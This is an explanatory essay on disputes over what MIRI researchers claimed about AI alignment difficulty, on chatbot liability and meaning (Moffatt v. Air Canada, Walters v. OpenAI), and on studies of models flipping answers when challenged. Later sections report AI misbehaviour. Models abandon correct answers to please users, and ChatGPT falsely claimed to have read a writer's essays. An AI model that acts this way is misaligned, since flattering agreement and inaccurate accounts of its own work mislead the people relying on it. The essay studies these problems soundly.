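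The MIRI researchers evidently believed both things. But the agenda also compares human intentions with pictures of cats. Programmers can't write down a rule that identifies cats, yet they can build a system that learns to do it from examples. The passage is good evidence that MIRI thought nobody could write the function by hand, and weaker evidence that it expected learning to fail. GPT-4 learned about human values from examples, which is roughly the method the agenda recommended, although the agenda called for a system that would also act on what it learned.

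Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Barnett argues that GPT-4 is already good at extracting preferences from what people have written. Bensinger thinks Soares was instead describing programmers looking inside an AI, finding the part of its model of the world that represents what a person wants, and connecting that part to the AI's own goals.

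The rest of Soares's paragraph, which Bensinger supplies, supports this reading. Soares worried that the connection would break as the AI's picture of the person changed, for example from a simple set of wants to a body made of cells and atoms. Asking a chatbot a moral question involves no such change, so the passage Barnett quotes doesn't support his claim. Barnett gets more support from another sentence in the paper, where Soares wrote that one way of teaching values requires "the construction of an outcome-classifier from value-labeled training data". Such a program, which learns from examples to sort outcomes by how good they are, is close to Barnett's function, though Soares doesn't say there that it would be hard to build.

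Barnett's best evidence may be a page from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained their ideas. Its author wrote that one would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". According to the page, every formal proposal as of 2017 for something that could work out this notion from evidence had quickly failed. The author therefore treats the function itself as an unsolved problem. However, the standard is much higher than an average person's judgement, and GPT-4 takes verbal descriptions rather than physical ones. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky doesn't need perfection, since Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone.

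Some of the disagreement comes from jargon. Barnett treats "value identification" and "value specification" as names for the problem of specifying his function. Bensinger says that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly adopted "value specification" for whatever would remain of the alignment problem once people could make an AI reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond. He says this remainder seemed "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem", and suspects MIRI's use of the term was "needlessly confusing".

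Barnett wrote that MIRI's researchers had called the problem hard "or at least non-trivial", and Bensinger agrees that they thought the part they called value specification was not trivial. But it was a smallish part of the problem, not an important one, and even that part included more than a list of good and bad outcomes. Judging by these texts, Barnett is right that MIRI's researchers worried about stating the objective correctly as well as about getting an AI to pursue it. But he hasn't shown that they would have considered a chatbot with an average person's moral judgement much progress.

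### Whether an assumption in a story is a claim

In 2007 Yudkowsky published "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. In its example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You ask the device to move her away from the building's centre, without saying that you want her alive and unhurt, and it throws her out. Barnett reads the essay as saying that the hard part is getting all the judgements you would make into the wish. He thinks GPT-4 is evidence against this, since it usually does what people mean and not only what they say.

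Bensinger admits that the device in the story is bad at understanding language, but says that the point does not depend on this. Even if the device could hold an intelligent conversation, you would still have to get the right content into its goals. He adds that Yudkowsky used the same example in a 2011 paper, where he said explicitly that the difficulty was with the utility function.

To test such a defence, suppose instead that the device understands perfectly that you want your mother alive. If it acts only on the wish as you worded it, it still throws her out of the building. If it acts on what you meant, it carries her to safety. The disaster therefore depends on whether the device acts on your wording or your meaning, not on whether it understands you. This supports Bensinger, because the essay's story works without a machine that misunderstands people. But it also helps Barnett, because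 GPT-4 normally acts on what people mean. When Barnett looked back on his post a year later, he made this his central point. He said people around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to the letter, and that language models mostly don't behave like that.

An author can use an assumption in a story without asserting that it is true of the real world. A physics teacher who asks about a frictionless slope isn't predicting that anyone will build one. But an author can turn an assumption into a claim by saying that it is realistic. Soares came close to this in a 2017 talk about *Fantasia*, the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic."

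Soares didn't say that every feature of the broom was realistic, and Bensinger thinks he meant only that it had the wrong objective. Soares's next remarks fit this reading, since he explained that Mickey's objective left out many things Mickey cared about. They also fit Barnett's view that leaving things out of the objective was a problem in its own right. Bensinger concedes that the example may not be very useful, and suggests that MIRI's future stories should specify that the AI understands English.

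Readers of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" have continued to disagree about which assumptions Yudkowsky was asserting, because they have no statement from the time about which features of the story carry over to real AI. In 2024 he added a clarification to the essay. In comments collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he explained that he had used an unintelligent device to discuss how complex the task is, not any particular machine that might perform it. Martin Randall, another forum user, replied that the essay also makes points about powerful genies. He said that readers of a parable have to work out which features transfer, and that someone who looks for heaven inside oysters has misunderstood the comparison of heaven to a pearl.

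Barnett told Yudkowsky that his intention didn't matter much. He said he was responding to what the essay clearly said, "rather than what was in your head at the time", which he had no way of knowing. Critics who doubt an author's authority over the meaning of a novel like *Fahrenheit 451* could say the same. This argument lets Barnett criticise the essay for what it conveys to a reasonable reader, whatever Yudkowsky had in mind. But his 2023 post was about what MIRI's researchers used to think, and that includes what was in Yudkowsky's head.

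In the same exchange, Yudkowsky objected to Barnett's use of "outer alignment" for the essay's subject. This newer term means the problem of specifying the right objective, as opposed to "inner alignment", getting an AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky said that someone else had invented the distinction years after he wrote the essay, and that he didn't divide the problem that way. Barnett answered that he was only using the term to label a problem the essay plainly describes. A critic may use a new word for an old idea, but if the author never separated the two problems, he can't have held a definite view about how hard one of them was on its own.

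### Quotations and the authors' later testimony

Yudkowsky and Bensinger say they remember what MIRI thought, while Barnett relies mainly on what it published. Bensinger saw that their word alone wouldn't satisfy anyone who suspected them of rewriting history, so he went through Barnett's quotations one by one and quoted other passages in which MIRI's researchers had said the opposite of what critics attributed to them. One was from a 2008 text in which Yudkowsky criticised his own youthful belief that a sufficiently smart AI would understand morality and therefore be moral.

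One reader, reviewing Barnett's post, thought that authors' memories should count for very little. If Alice read Yudkowsky's essays in 2008 and Bob read them in 2024, Bob knows better what they say, and the reader thought this applied to Yudkowsky too. This is right about the words on the page but less convincing about Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he may remember reasons and arguments that he never wrote down.

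Yudkowsky has sometimes misremembered past discussions. He once explained that, when discussing a game between smart and dumb players some 15 years earlier, he had not meant players as dumb as humans. He said he hadn't realised that anyone was talking about humans, and apologised for the confusion. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the discussion, then pointed to a comment in which Yudkowsky seemed clearly to be talking about a game between a smart player and a human, Dai himself. On another occasion, Yudkowsky accused a critic of overlooking an earlier reply, then corrected himself because he had misremembered which argument he had replied to. He has also written, "I don't always remember my previous positions all that well."

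Readers also rely on memory, and people generally remember the gist of what they read or hear for longer than the exact words. Barnett introduced his evidence by saying that he "distinctly" recalled MIRI making a big deal of value identification.

The gist someone remembers may include things the author never wrote, so both sides could be sincere and wrong. Someone who read about the Outcome Pump in 2008 might have inferred that AIs would be bad at understanding people, and later remember Yudkowsky saying so. Yudkowsky might have taken for granted the difference between understanding and caring while he wrote, and later remember spelling it out more often than he did. Rereading the original texts can correct both errors, although it can't show what an author believed but didn't write.

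Critics and defenders of MIRI often use the title of an old essay by Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", as a slogan for the idea that an AI might understand our wishes and ignore them. Barnett argued that the essay actually warns of an AI that cares too much about the exact goal its programmers gave it. Bensinger agreed. He said he would have endorsed the slogan's idea at the time, but that as far as he remembered, the essay didn't state it explicitly. He also thought some of what he had written was false or confusing. His account is more credible because these concessions went against his interest.

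Bensinger added that he wrote the essay before he worked at MIRI. This matters because a person contradicts himself only if he made both statements, and Barnett often writes of "MIRI people" as if they were one speaker. Barnett acknowledged in a footnote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger have their own views, but thought they had said broadly similar things on this subject. It is fair to treat a research agenda published in MIRI's name as MIRI's statement, but not an essay by a future employee. Similarly, a remark by Soares doesn't commit Yudkowsky unless Yudkowsky endorsed it.

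The best evidence would be a conversation, email or draft from before GPT-4 that addressed whether a program that judged outcomes as well as an average person would solve a hard part of the problem. Such a record would be stronger evidence than later recollections. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as wishing that all of his past conversations were in one archive so that he could search it for proof.

### What silence in the record shows

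Bensinger also argued that if MIRI's researchers had thought alignment was hard because AIs are bad at language, it should be easy to find one of them saying so at some point in 20 years. He said the obvious explanation for the lack of any such statement is that they didn't believe it.

The absence of a statement is stronger evidence that MIRI's researchers didn't hold a view if they would have been likely to state it. Suppose a search would find a plain statement 90% of the time if they had held the view, and never if they hadn't. Finding nothing would then divide the odds that they held it by ten. But people seldom state what they take for granted. If the search would find a statement only 20% of the time when they held the view, finding nothing would divide the odds by just 1.25.

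A belief about why alignment is hard was central to MIRI's work, so the higher figure is more realistic, and Bensinger's argument is strong against the view he describes. But Barnett had said that he wasn't ascribing that view to MIRI. The argument is weaker against Barnett's actual claim, because he cites several passages in which MIRI's researchers at least seem to say that specifying values is difficult.

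What MIRI left unsaid also weakens Bensinger's case. He found several old statements that understanding human values isn't enough, but he would be in a stronger position if he could also quote someone at MIRI saying before GPT-4 that a usable judge of outcomes would hardly help. Yudkowsky said such statements are scarce because nobody at MIRI expected anything like GPT-4, so they didn't word every explanation to guard against misreadings after it appeared. This is plausible, but it means their silence shows little about how they would have judged GPT-4 in advance.

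Barnett cited a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett took this as some support for the idea that Yudkowsky expected AIs to grasp human concepts only shortly before they became superintelligent. Bensinger objected that a forecast about timing isn't a claim about what makes alignment hard.

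They were partly addressing different questions. Barnett suggested that the forecast could explain why MIRI thought objectives would be so hard to specify. If AIs understood language only at the last moment, people would have no time to use that understanding to help with alignment. That is a reasonable guess about an unstated premise, but "Well said" is weak evidence for it. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AIs to become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views about AI.

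Barnett and Bensinger both chose their quotations after taking a side. A fair test would need people from neither side to agree on what counts as stating each view and then search all of MIRI's writings.

### The charge that no evidence could count

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the subject with Erdil and Besiroglu, with whom he had founded the AI company Mechanize. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewers argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to predict either language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, yet said their theory had always allowed for any new evidence that seemed to count against it.

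This charge no longer depends on what MIRI's old texts meant. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares are either reinterpreting their past claims or made claims so vague that they fit any observation, and that "the result is the same". That may be right as a criticism of the theory, but the two faults reflect differently on Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are reinterpreting their claims, they are misreporting what they used to say, whereas if they were vague from the start, they may be reporting it accurately.

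A third possibility is that the claims were definite but concerned something GPT-4 can't test. If Yudkowsky always meant that a superintelligence would understand people and not care about them, his prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and a helpful chatbot doesn't refute it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice. That objection is serious, but it would show that Yudkowsky's claims are hard to check, not that he contradicted himself.

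MIRI's researchers acknowledge that they have changed their minds about some things. Bensinger's concession about language is one example. Yudkowsky has written that the success of deep learning, the method behind language models, made him much more pessimistic because its results are so opaque. But he thought it was slightly good news that language models might become central to AI, since plain sentences might then play an essential part in how an AI thinks.

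Several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader reposted the essay, were about the demand for evidence. One commenter argued that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, so the case for expecting it must rest on reasoning. Another thought that Barnett and colleagues had spent too much effort denying that AIs have alien preferences, because a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous too. Neither reply addressed whether MIRI's researchers have correctly described their own earlier claims.

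A commenter in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a forum discussion, applies a more practical standard, which is whether trusting MIRI's writing would have led to good predictions. After reading a lot of MIRI's work, the commenter understood it to predict an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had built anything comparable. In 2018 or 2019 the commenter thought this completely implausible. People now say that it was only a scenario MIRI hadn't ruled out. The commenter doesn't know whether that is true, but is sure that trusting MIRI's writing, as the commenter understood it, would have led to bad predictions. So even if MIRI's statements are consistent, the earlier ones may have given careful readers false expectations.

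## Air Canada's chatbot and whether a machine's words are anyone's statement

The arguments over MIRI were about texts that people had written, so each side could ask what the writers had meant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's answer that perhaps nobody had meant.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that anyone who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could submit the ticket for a reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

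Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, after the first flight and a day before the second. Air Canada refused a refund. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline explained that its policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer in February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

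Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He thought the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

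Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information and had not taken that care, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with automated tools that people programmed in advance. But Air Canada's chatbot may have been such a tool, and an employee may have written its whole answer. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

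### Who contradicted whom

Under Rivers's ruling, Air Canada contradicted itself, because it gave two conflicting accounts of its policy on the same website at the same time and had withdrawn neither. If the chatbot had been a separate speaker, it and the airline would have disagreed, but neither would have contradicted itself.

It is less clear that the two statements conflict. The chatbot's answer told people who had already travelled how to submit a request, but did not say that the airline would grant it. If it had added, "We refuse all such requests," the answer would have been absurd but not contradictory. By Grice's test, the offer of a late discount was therefore an implicature, and the web page conflicted only with that implicature.

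A court overturned Bronston's perjury conviction because of the gap between what he said and what he implied. A similar gap did not help Air Canada, because a company can be liable for a representation that is merely misleading.

### ChatGPT and the radio host

Unlike Air Canada, OpenAI won its case, in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output.

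Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out the first of Judge Tracie Cason's three grounds for dismissing the claim. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary as factual. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before, and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), Cason also wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccuracies.

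Walters had already tried to answer the point about warnings. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". This is a good objection to the idea that a company can escape liability just by adding disclaimers, since people often believe gossip anyway. It is less effective against a ruling that also relied on what Riehl knew. The ruling settles little about a reader who had never heard of the lawsuit and might reasonably have believed the summary.

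Rivers asked whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's words, and Cason asked how a reasonable reader would have understood the output in the other case. Neither had to decide what a chatbot meant. Both treated the output as English sentences with their usual meanings, as most people do. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the sentences come from a language model.

### The case that the output is meaningless

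In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying to one of them, posing as the other. It manages small talk, but when that person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

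*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) traces this argument to a definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. Bender and Koller thought a system trained only on text could not learn that relation. Developers now train many models on images too, and today's models give sensible advice in many situations like the bear attack, so the argument can no longer rely on models failing in such situations.

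Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on what models get wrong:

1. A string of letters means nothing in itself. People could use the same string to mean any number of things.
2. What it means on a particular occasion depends partly on the intentions of whoever produces it.
3. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
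4. The strings they produce are therefore meaningless.

They support the second step with an example. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although none of her listeners recognised it. It is enough that she has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that a thought containing one of them caused her to speak, even if she never thought about the word's meaning.

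For the third step, they describe how a model splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers. They argue that "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing in the model could determine which kind is meant. They also point out that a model chooses each token partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. In their view, the model doesn't contradict itself when this happens, because its answers don't express anything that could be true or false.

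The argument about "bat" applies only to the first stage of processing. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model starts with the same numbers for every occurrence of a token but adjusts them to fit the surrounding words. "Bat" can therefore end up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any set of numbers is open to many interpretations. But so is the activity of Sita's brain, and they would need to explain why that activity is about bats. If they answer that she has seen bats, their argument depends on contact with the world after all, as Bender and Koller's did.

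People learn things from chatbots, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by pretence. If an ant's trail happened to spell out Sita's sentence, a passer-by could read it as if an English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers supply this way ersatz meaning. When somebody asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, she sensibly takes "bat" to mean the animal, since that makes the answer relevant and probably true.

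If a language model produced the answer about bereavement fares, on this account Moffatt supplied its meaning. Air Canada could still be at fault for showing customers a text they would predictably read as Moffatt did.

### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if whoever produces it has communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second.

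Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025, when she wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. She asked whether it was really reading them, since it hadn't mentioned her references to Madonna or Instagram. The reply included "I am actually reading them—every word" and praised a line about Madonna that she had not written. A later reply gave "I never saw them" as the reason for the earlier omission. Critics want to call the first reply false and point out that the second conflicts with it. Stone and Stojnić argue that critics can do this only if both replies mean something.

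Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that ersatz meaning is enough for this kind of criticism. Stone and Stojnić find such talk evasive, and worry that it would make all meaning, even in human speech, depend on how the audience takes it. They also give examples in which a speaker's words mean something other than what the speaker had in mind. In one, a doctor points at Room 9, glances at his watch and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, at 6 p.m. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at 7 p.m. can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

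This shows that words can mean something the speaker didn't have in mind. It doesn't show that they can mean something when the speaker has nothing in mind, because the doctor was at least trying to speak English and refer to somebody. His case also conflicts with Sita's, in which the speaker's intention prevailed over what the words suggested to everyone else. Judgements about such examples may be too unstable to support either side.

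Another argument relies on the work of J. L. Austin, the British philosopher whose lectures began the study of speech acts. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Austin called uttering words as part of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar, a phatic act.
2. A person can perform a phatic act without knowing what the words mean. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb.
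3. The words keep their usual meaning when he does this. The sentence means that the dog barks, so he may say something true without knowing what he has said.
4. Language models produce words in a way that is sensitive to grammar.
5. Their words therefore keep their usual meaning too.

The evidence for the fourth step is strong. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". Modern models generally favour "are" over "is" in sentences like this, even though the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, it made more agreement mistakes. Green denies that dust that happens to settle in the shape of a sentence contains any words, because the dust has no such sensitivity to grammar.

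But sensitivity to grammar doesn't determine meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its members wrote the same strings of words as English speakers, a model trained on their texts would probably produce the same output as one trained on English. Green could reply that real models' output is English because they learned from English texts. But then the words get their meaning from their history, and grammar plays a smaller part.

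Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea that words inherit meaning from their history. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because the original was. A simple program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name with one chosen at random, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever thought this before, but the sentence is meaningful and false. It is meaningful because its words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the original sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do something similar, since models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text.

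Names pose a problem for views of this kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. Its training text mentioned many people called Muhammad but probably not this one, so it's unclear how the name could have inherited a reference to him.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains such cases by what a system is for. In its example, a father and son both named Samuel share an email account, and their bank sends an automated message to "Samuel". The message is for one of them in particular, although no bank employee was thinking of either. A thermostat's display can likewise be true because its designers made it to show the temperature. On this view, ChatGPT's output can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers.

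Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model for different purposes, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people. They think it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić add that nobody designs what a chatbot's particular sentences express, whereas the programmers of an automated weather report decide which words will convey which data. Purpose is still a plausible guide to the Air Canada case, because the airline provided the chatbot to answer questions about topics such as fares, so its answers were supposed to match the airline's policy.

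### The case that models have intentions

One could also keep the link between meaning and intention, and argue that language models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald make a case for this in the second half of their paper, because they think inherited meaning can't explain how a model uses a new name:

1. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and became involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror.
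2. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it could not have inherited this reference from the training text.
3. A simple explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This also helps to predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.
4. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is well explained by attributing them to it.
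5. The example is therefore evidence that the model has intentions, at least for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true.

They also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. The things named would not have existed before the model drew them. They expect models to pass but did not test this systematically.

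A sceptic can say that the name refers to Robespierre because the user who wrote the prompt wanted it to stand for a real person. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to him if a program had generated the prompt by chance. This is only an intuition, and someone who thinks the meaning comes from users is unlikely to share it. Lederman and Mahowald think an explanation based on the reader is more promising, but it would have to explain why a model's output is meaningful when the same words, blown into the sand by the wind, are not.

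Even if a model intends a name to stand for Robespierre, it may lack the intentions towards a hearer that Grice's analysis requires. Stone and Stojnić doubt that training gives chatbots such intentions, because developers reward them for text that human raters prefer and not for conveying any particular claim. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because its training has favoured the word "Yes" whatever the rest of the sentence means.

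This is a reason for doubt but not a proof. Millière and Buckner warn that rewarding a model for predicting text doesn't show that this is all it does. The same caution applies to rewarding it for producing pleasing text, because a system can acquire abilities that nobody rewarded directly.

### Whether a chatbot can imply something

The usual meaning of the chatbot's words doesn't fully explain what Moffatt understood, because the offer of a late discount was only implied. Moffatt could have inferred it from the form and deadline the answer included for people who had already travelled. Both would be pointless if Air Canada always refused those people, so it presumably accepted some late requests.

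If an employee wrote the answer in advance, she may have meant customers to conclude that late requests could succeed. If a language model produced it without any intentions, then on Grice's account nobody implied anything, and Moffatt drew an inference much as a detective does from a footprint. Unlike a footprint, however, the chatbot's words answered a question, and Air Canada presented the chatbot as a source of help, which gave customers a reason to expect relevant answers. If an implicature is whatever readers are entitled to infer from that expectation, the answer implied that late requests could succeed, even if nobody meant it to.

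Showing that a model implies things in Grice's stricter sense would be harder. An experimenter could ask the model to hint at a surprise party without mentioning one, and check whether it changes the hint when the reader knows different facts. That would suggest the model chooses its words for what the reader will infer, though a sceptic could still attribute the hints to patterns in the training text.

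Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied how models respond to users who share something, such as a finished project, and want either recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier could tell which they wanted from the internal activity of each of six models, but three of the models failed to act on this by default. They might criticise the code of someone who only wanted to show it off. So a model can contain information about what a user means without using it in its reply. The experiment did not test whether models can give hints themselves.

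*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on G. E. Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, yet it sounds wrong, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The models largely recognised that such sentences are odd. They followed a norm of assertion when speaking but did not use it when listening, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about such sentences. A model can therefore judge an utterance correctly without reasoning from the speaker's position, as hearers do in Grice's account.

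### Commitment to words that nobody meant

Rivers held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answer without asking whether anybody had meant it. A misprinted railway timetable is an older example of such responsibility. If a printer swaps two digits, the 9.15 train is listed as the 9.51. Nobody at the railway meant that the train leaves at 9.51, but a passenger who misses it can fairly complain to the railway.

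Both companies presented words to the public as their own information, in circumstances where it was reasonable to rely on them. That seems to be enough for a commitment, whether the words have a meaning of their own or only one that readers predictably supply. A follower of Grice might object that Air Canada did have a relevant intention, since it wanted customers to treat the chatbot's answers as information from the airline. But the words of the answer, not that general intention, determine what Air Canada became committed to when Moffatt asked.

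Whether a chatbot can take on commitments of its own is a different question. Austin called acts such as asserting and promising illocutionary acts, and on Green's account a speaker who performs one commits herself to what she says. Green leaves open whether language models can do this. Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that they can't. He accepts that models are good at following the norms of language, but thinks they lack the capacity to own a commitment and answer for it. He warns that if people overlook this difference, companies may avoid answering for the harm their systems do. Air Canada's defence would have had this effect, because Moffatt could not have collected a refund from the chatbot.

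Legal liability is narrower than commitment in the ordinary sense. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care. A more careful company might have owed nothing for the same wrong answer, though customers could still have expected it to correct the error. Warnings can also limit what readers may rely on, as they did for Riehl. But if an airline attached the equivalent of Hamblin's "no commitment" to every answer, customers would have little reason to use its chatbot.

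The award nearly held Air Canada to the offer that the chatbot's answer had implied. Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, but he measured the loss as the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. In February 2023, the airline's representative admitted that the answer was misleading, which in effect withdrew it. The withdrawal could protect later customers, but Moffatt had bought the tickets three months earlier.

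## A chatbot that changes its answer when challenged, and whether it has beliefs

Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answer even if the chatbot believed nothing. But users often want to know whether a chatbot believes what it tells them, since this affects how much they can trust it. A simple test is to ask it "Are you sure?" A person with a settled belief normally repeats it, unless the question makes her notice a mistake. Language models often apologise and give a different answer when asked this.

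A chatbot that answers A and then, when challenged, says "Sorry, it's B" has withdrawn its first answer, so it doesn't contradict itself. A person who drops an opinion as soon as somebody questions it doesn't contradict herself either, but we might doubt that she ever held the opinion. We might also doubt that the chatbot ever believed its first answer.

### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran this test on ten language models and called it the FlipFlop experiment. A program playing the user asked questions with a fixed set of possible answers, on subjects such as science, law and logical fallacies, and then challenged every answer. It used five challenges, including "Are you sure?" and one in which the user disagreed and claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics. If the model's reply was unclear, the program asked for a final answer.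 Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 |
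| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | −35.1 |

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Accuracy fell anyway, because most first answers were right. If a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and changes 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains at most three.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Models changed their answers 24% of the time after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither challenge gives a reason, but a sensible listener could take the second as weak evidence that the user knows better.

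### What newer models do

Newer models still change their answers when challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers while others strongly resisted the challenge, and their initial accuracy didn't fully explain the difference.

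*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 45 models on choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The test compares a neutral question with the same sentence followed by "right?" Adding that word made some models more likely to agree and others less likely, by up to 32 percentage points in either direction. Newer models tended to resist users who sounded confident, but nearly all models agreed with users who sounded tentative. A tentative user also makes a weaker claim, which may be easier to accept. A model that disagrees because the user wants agreement does not have a more settled view than one that gives in.

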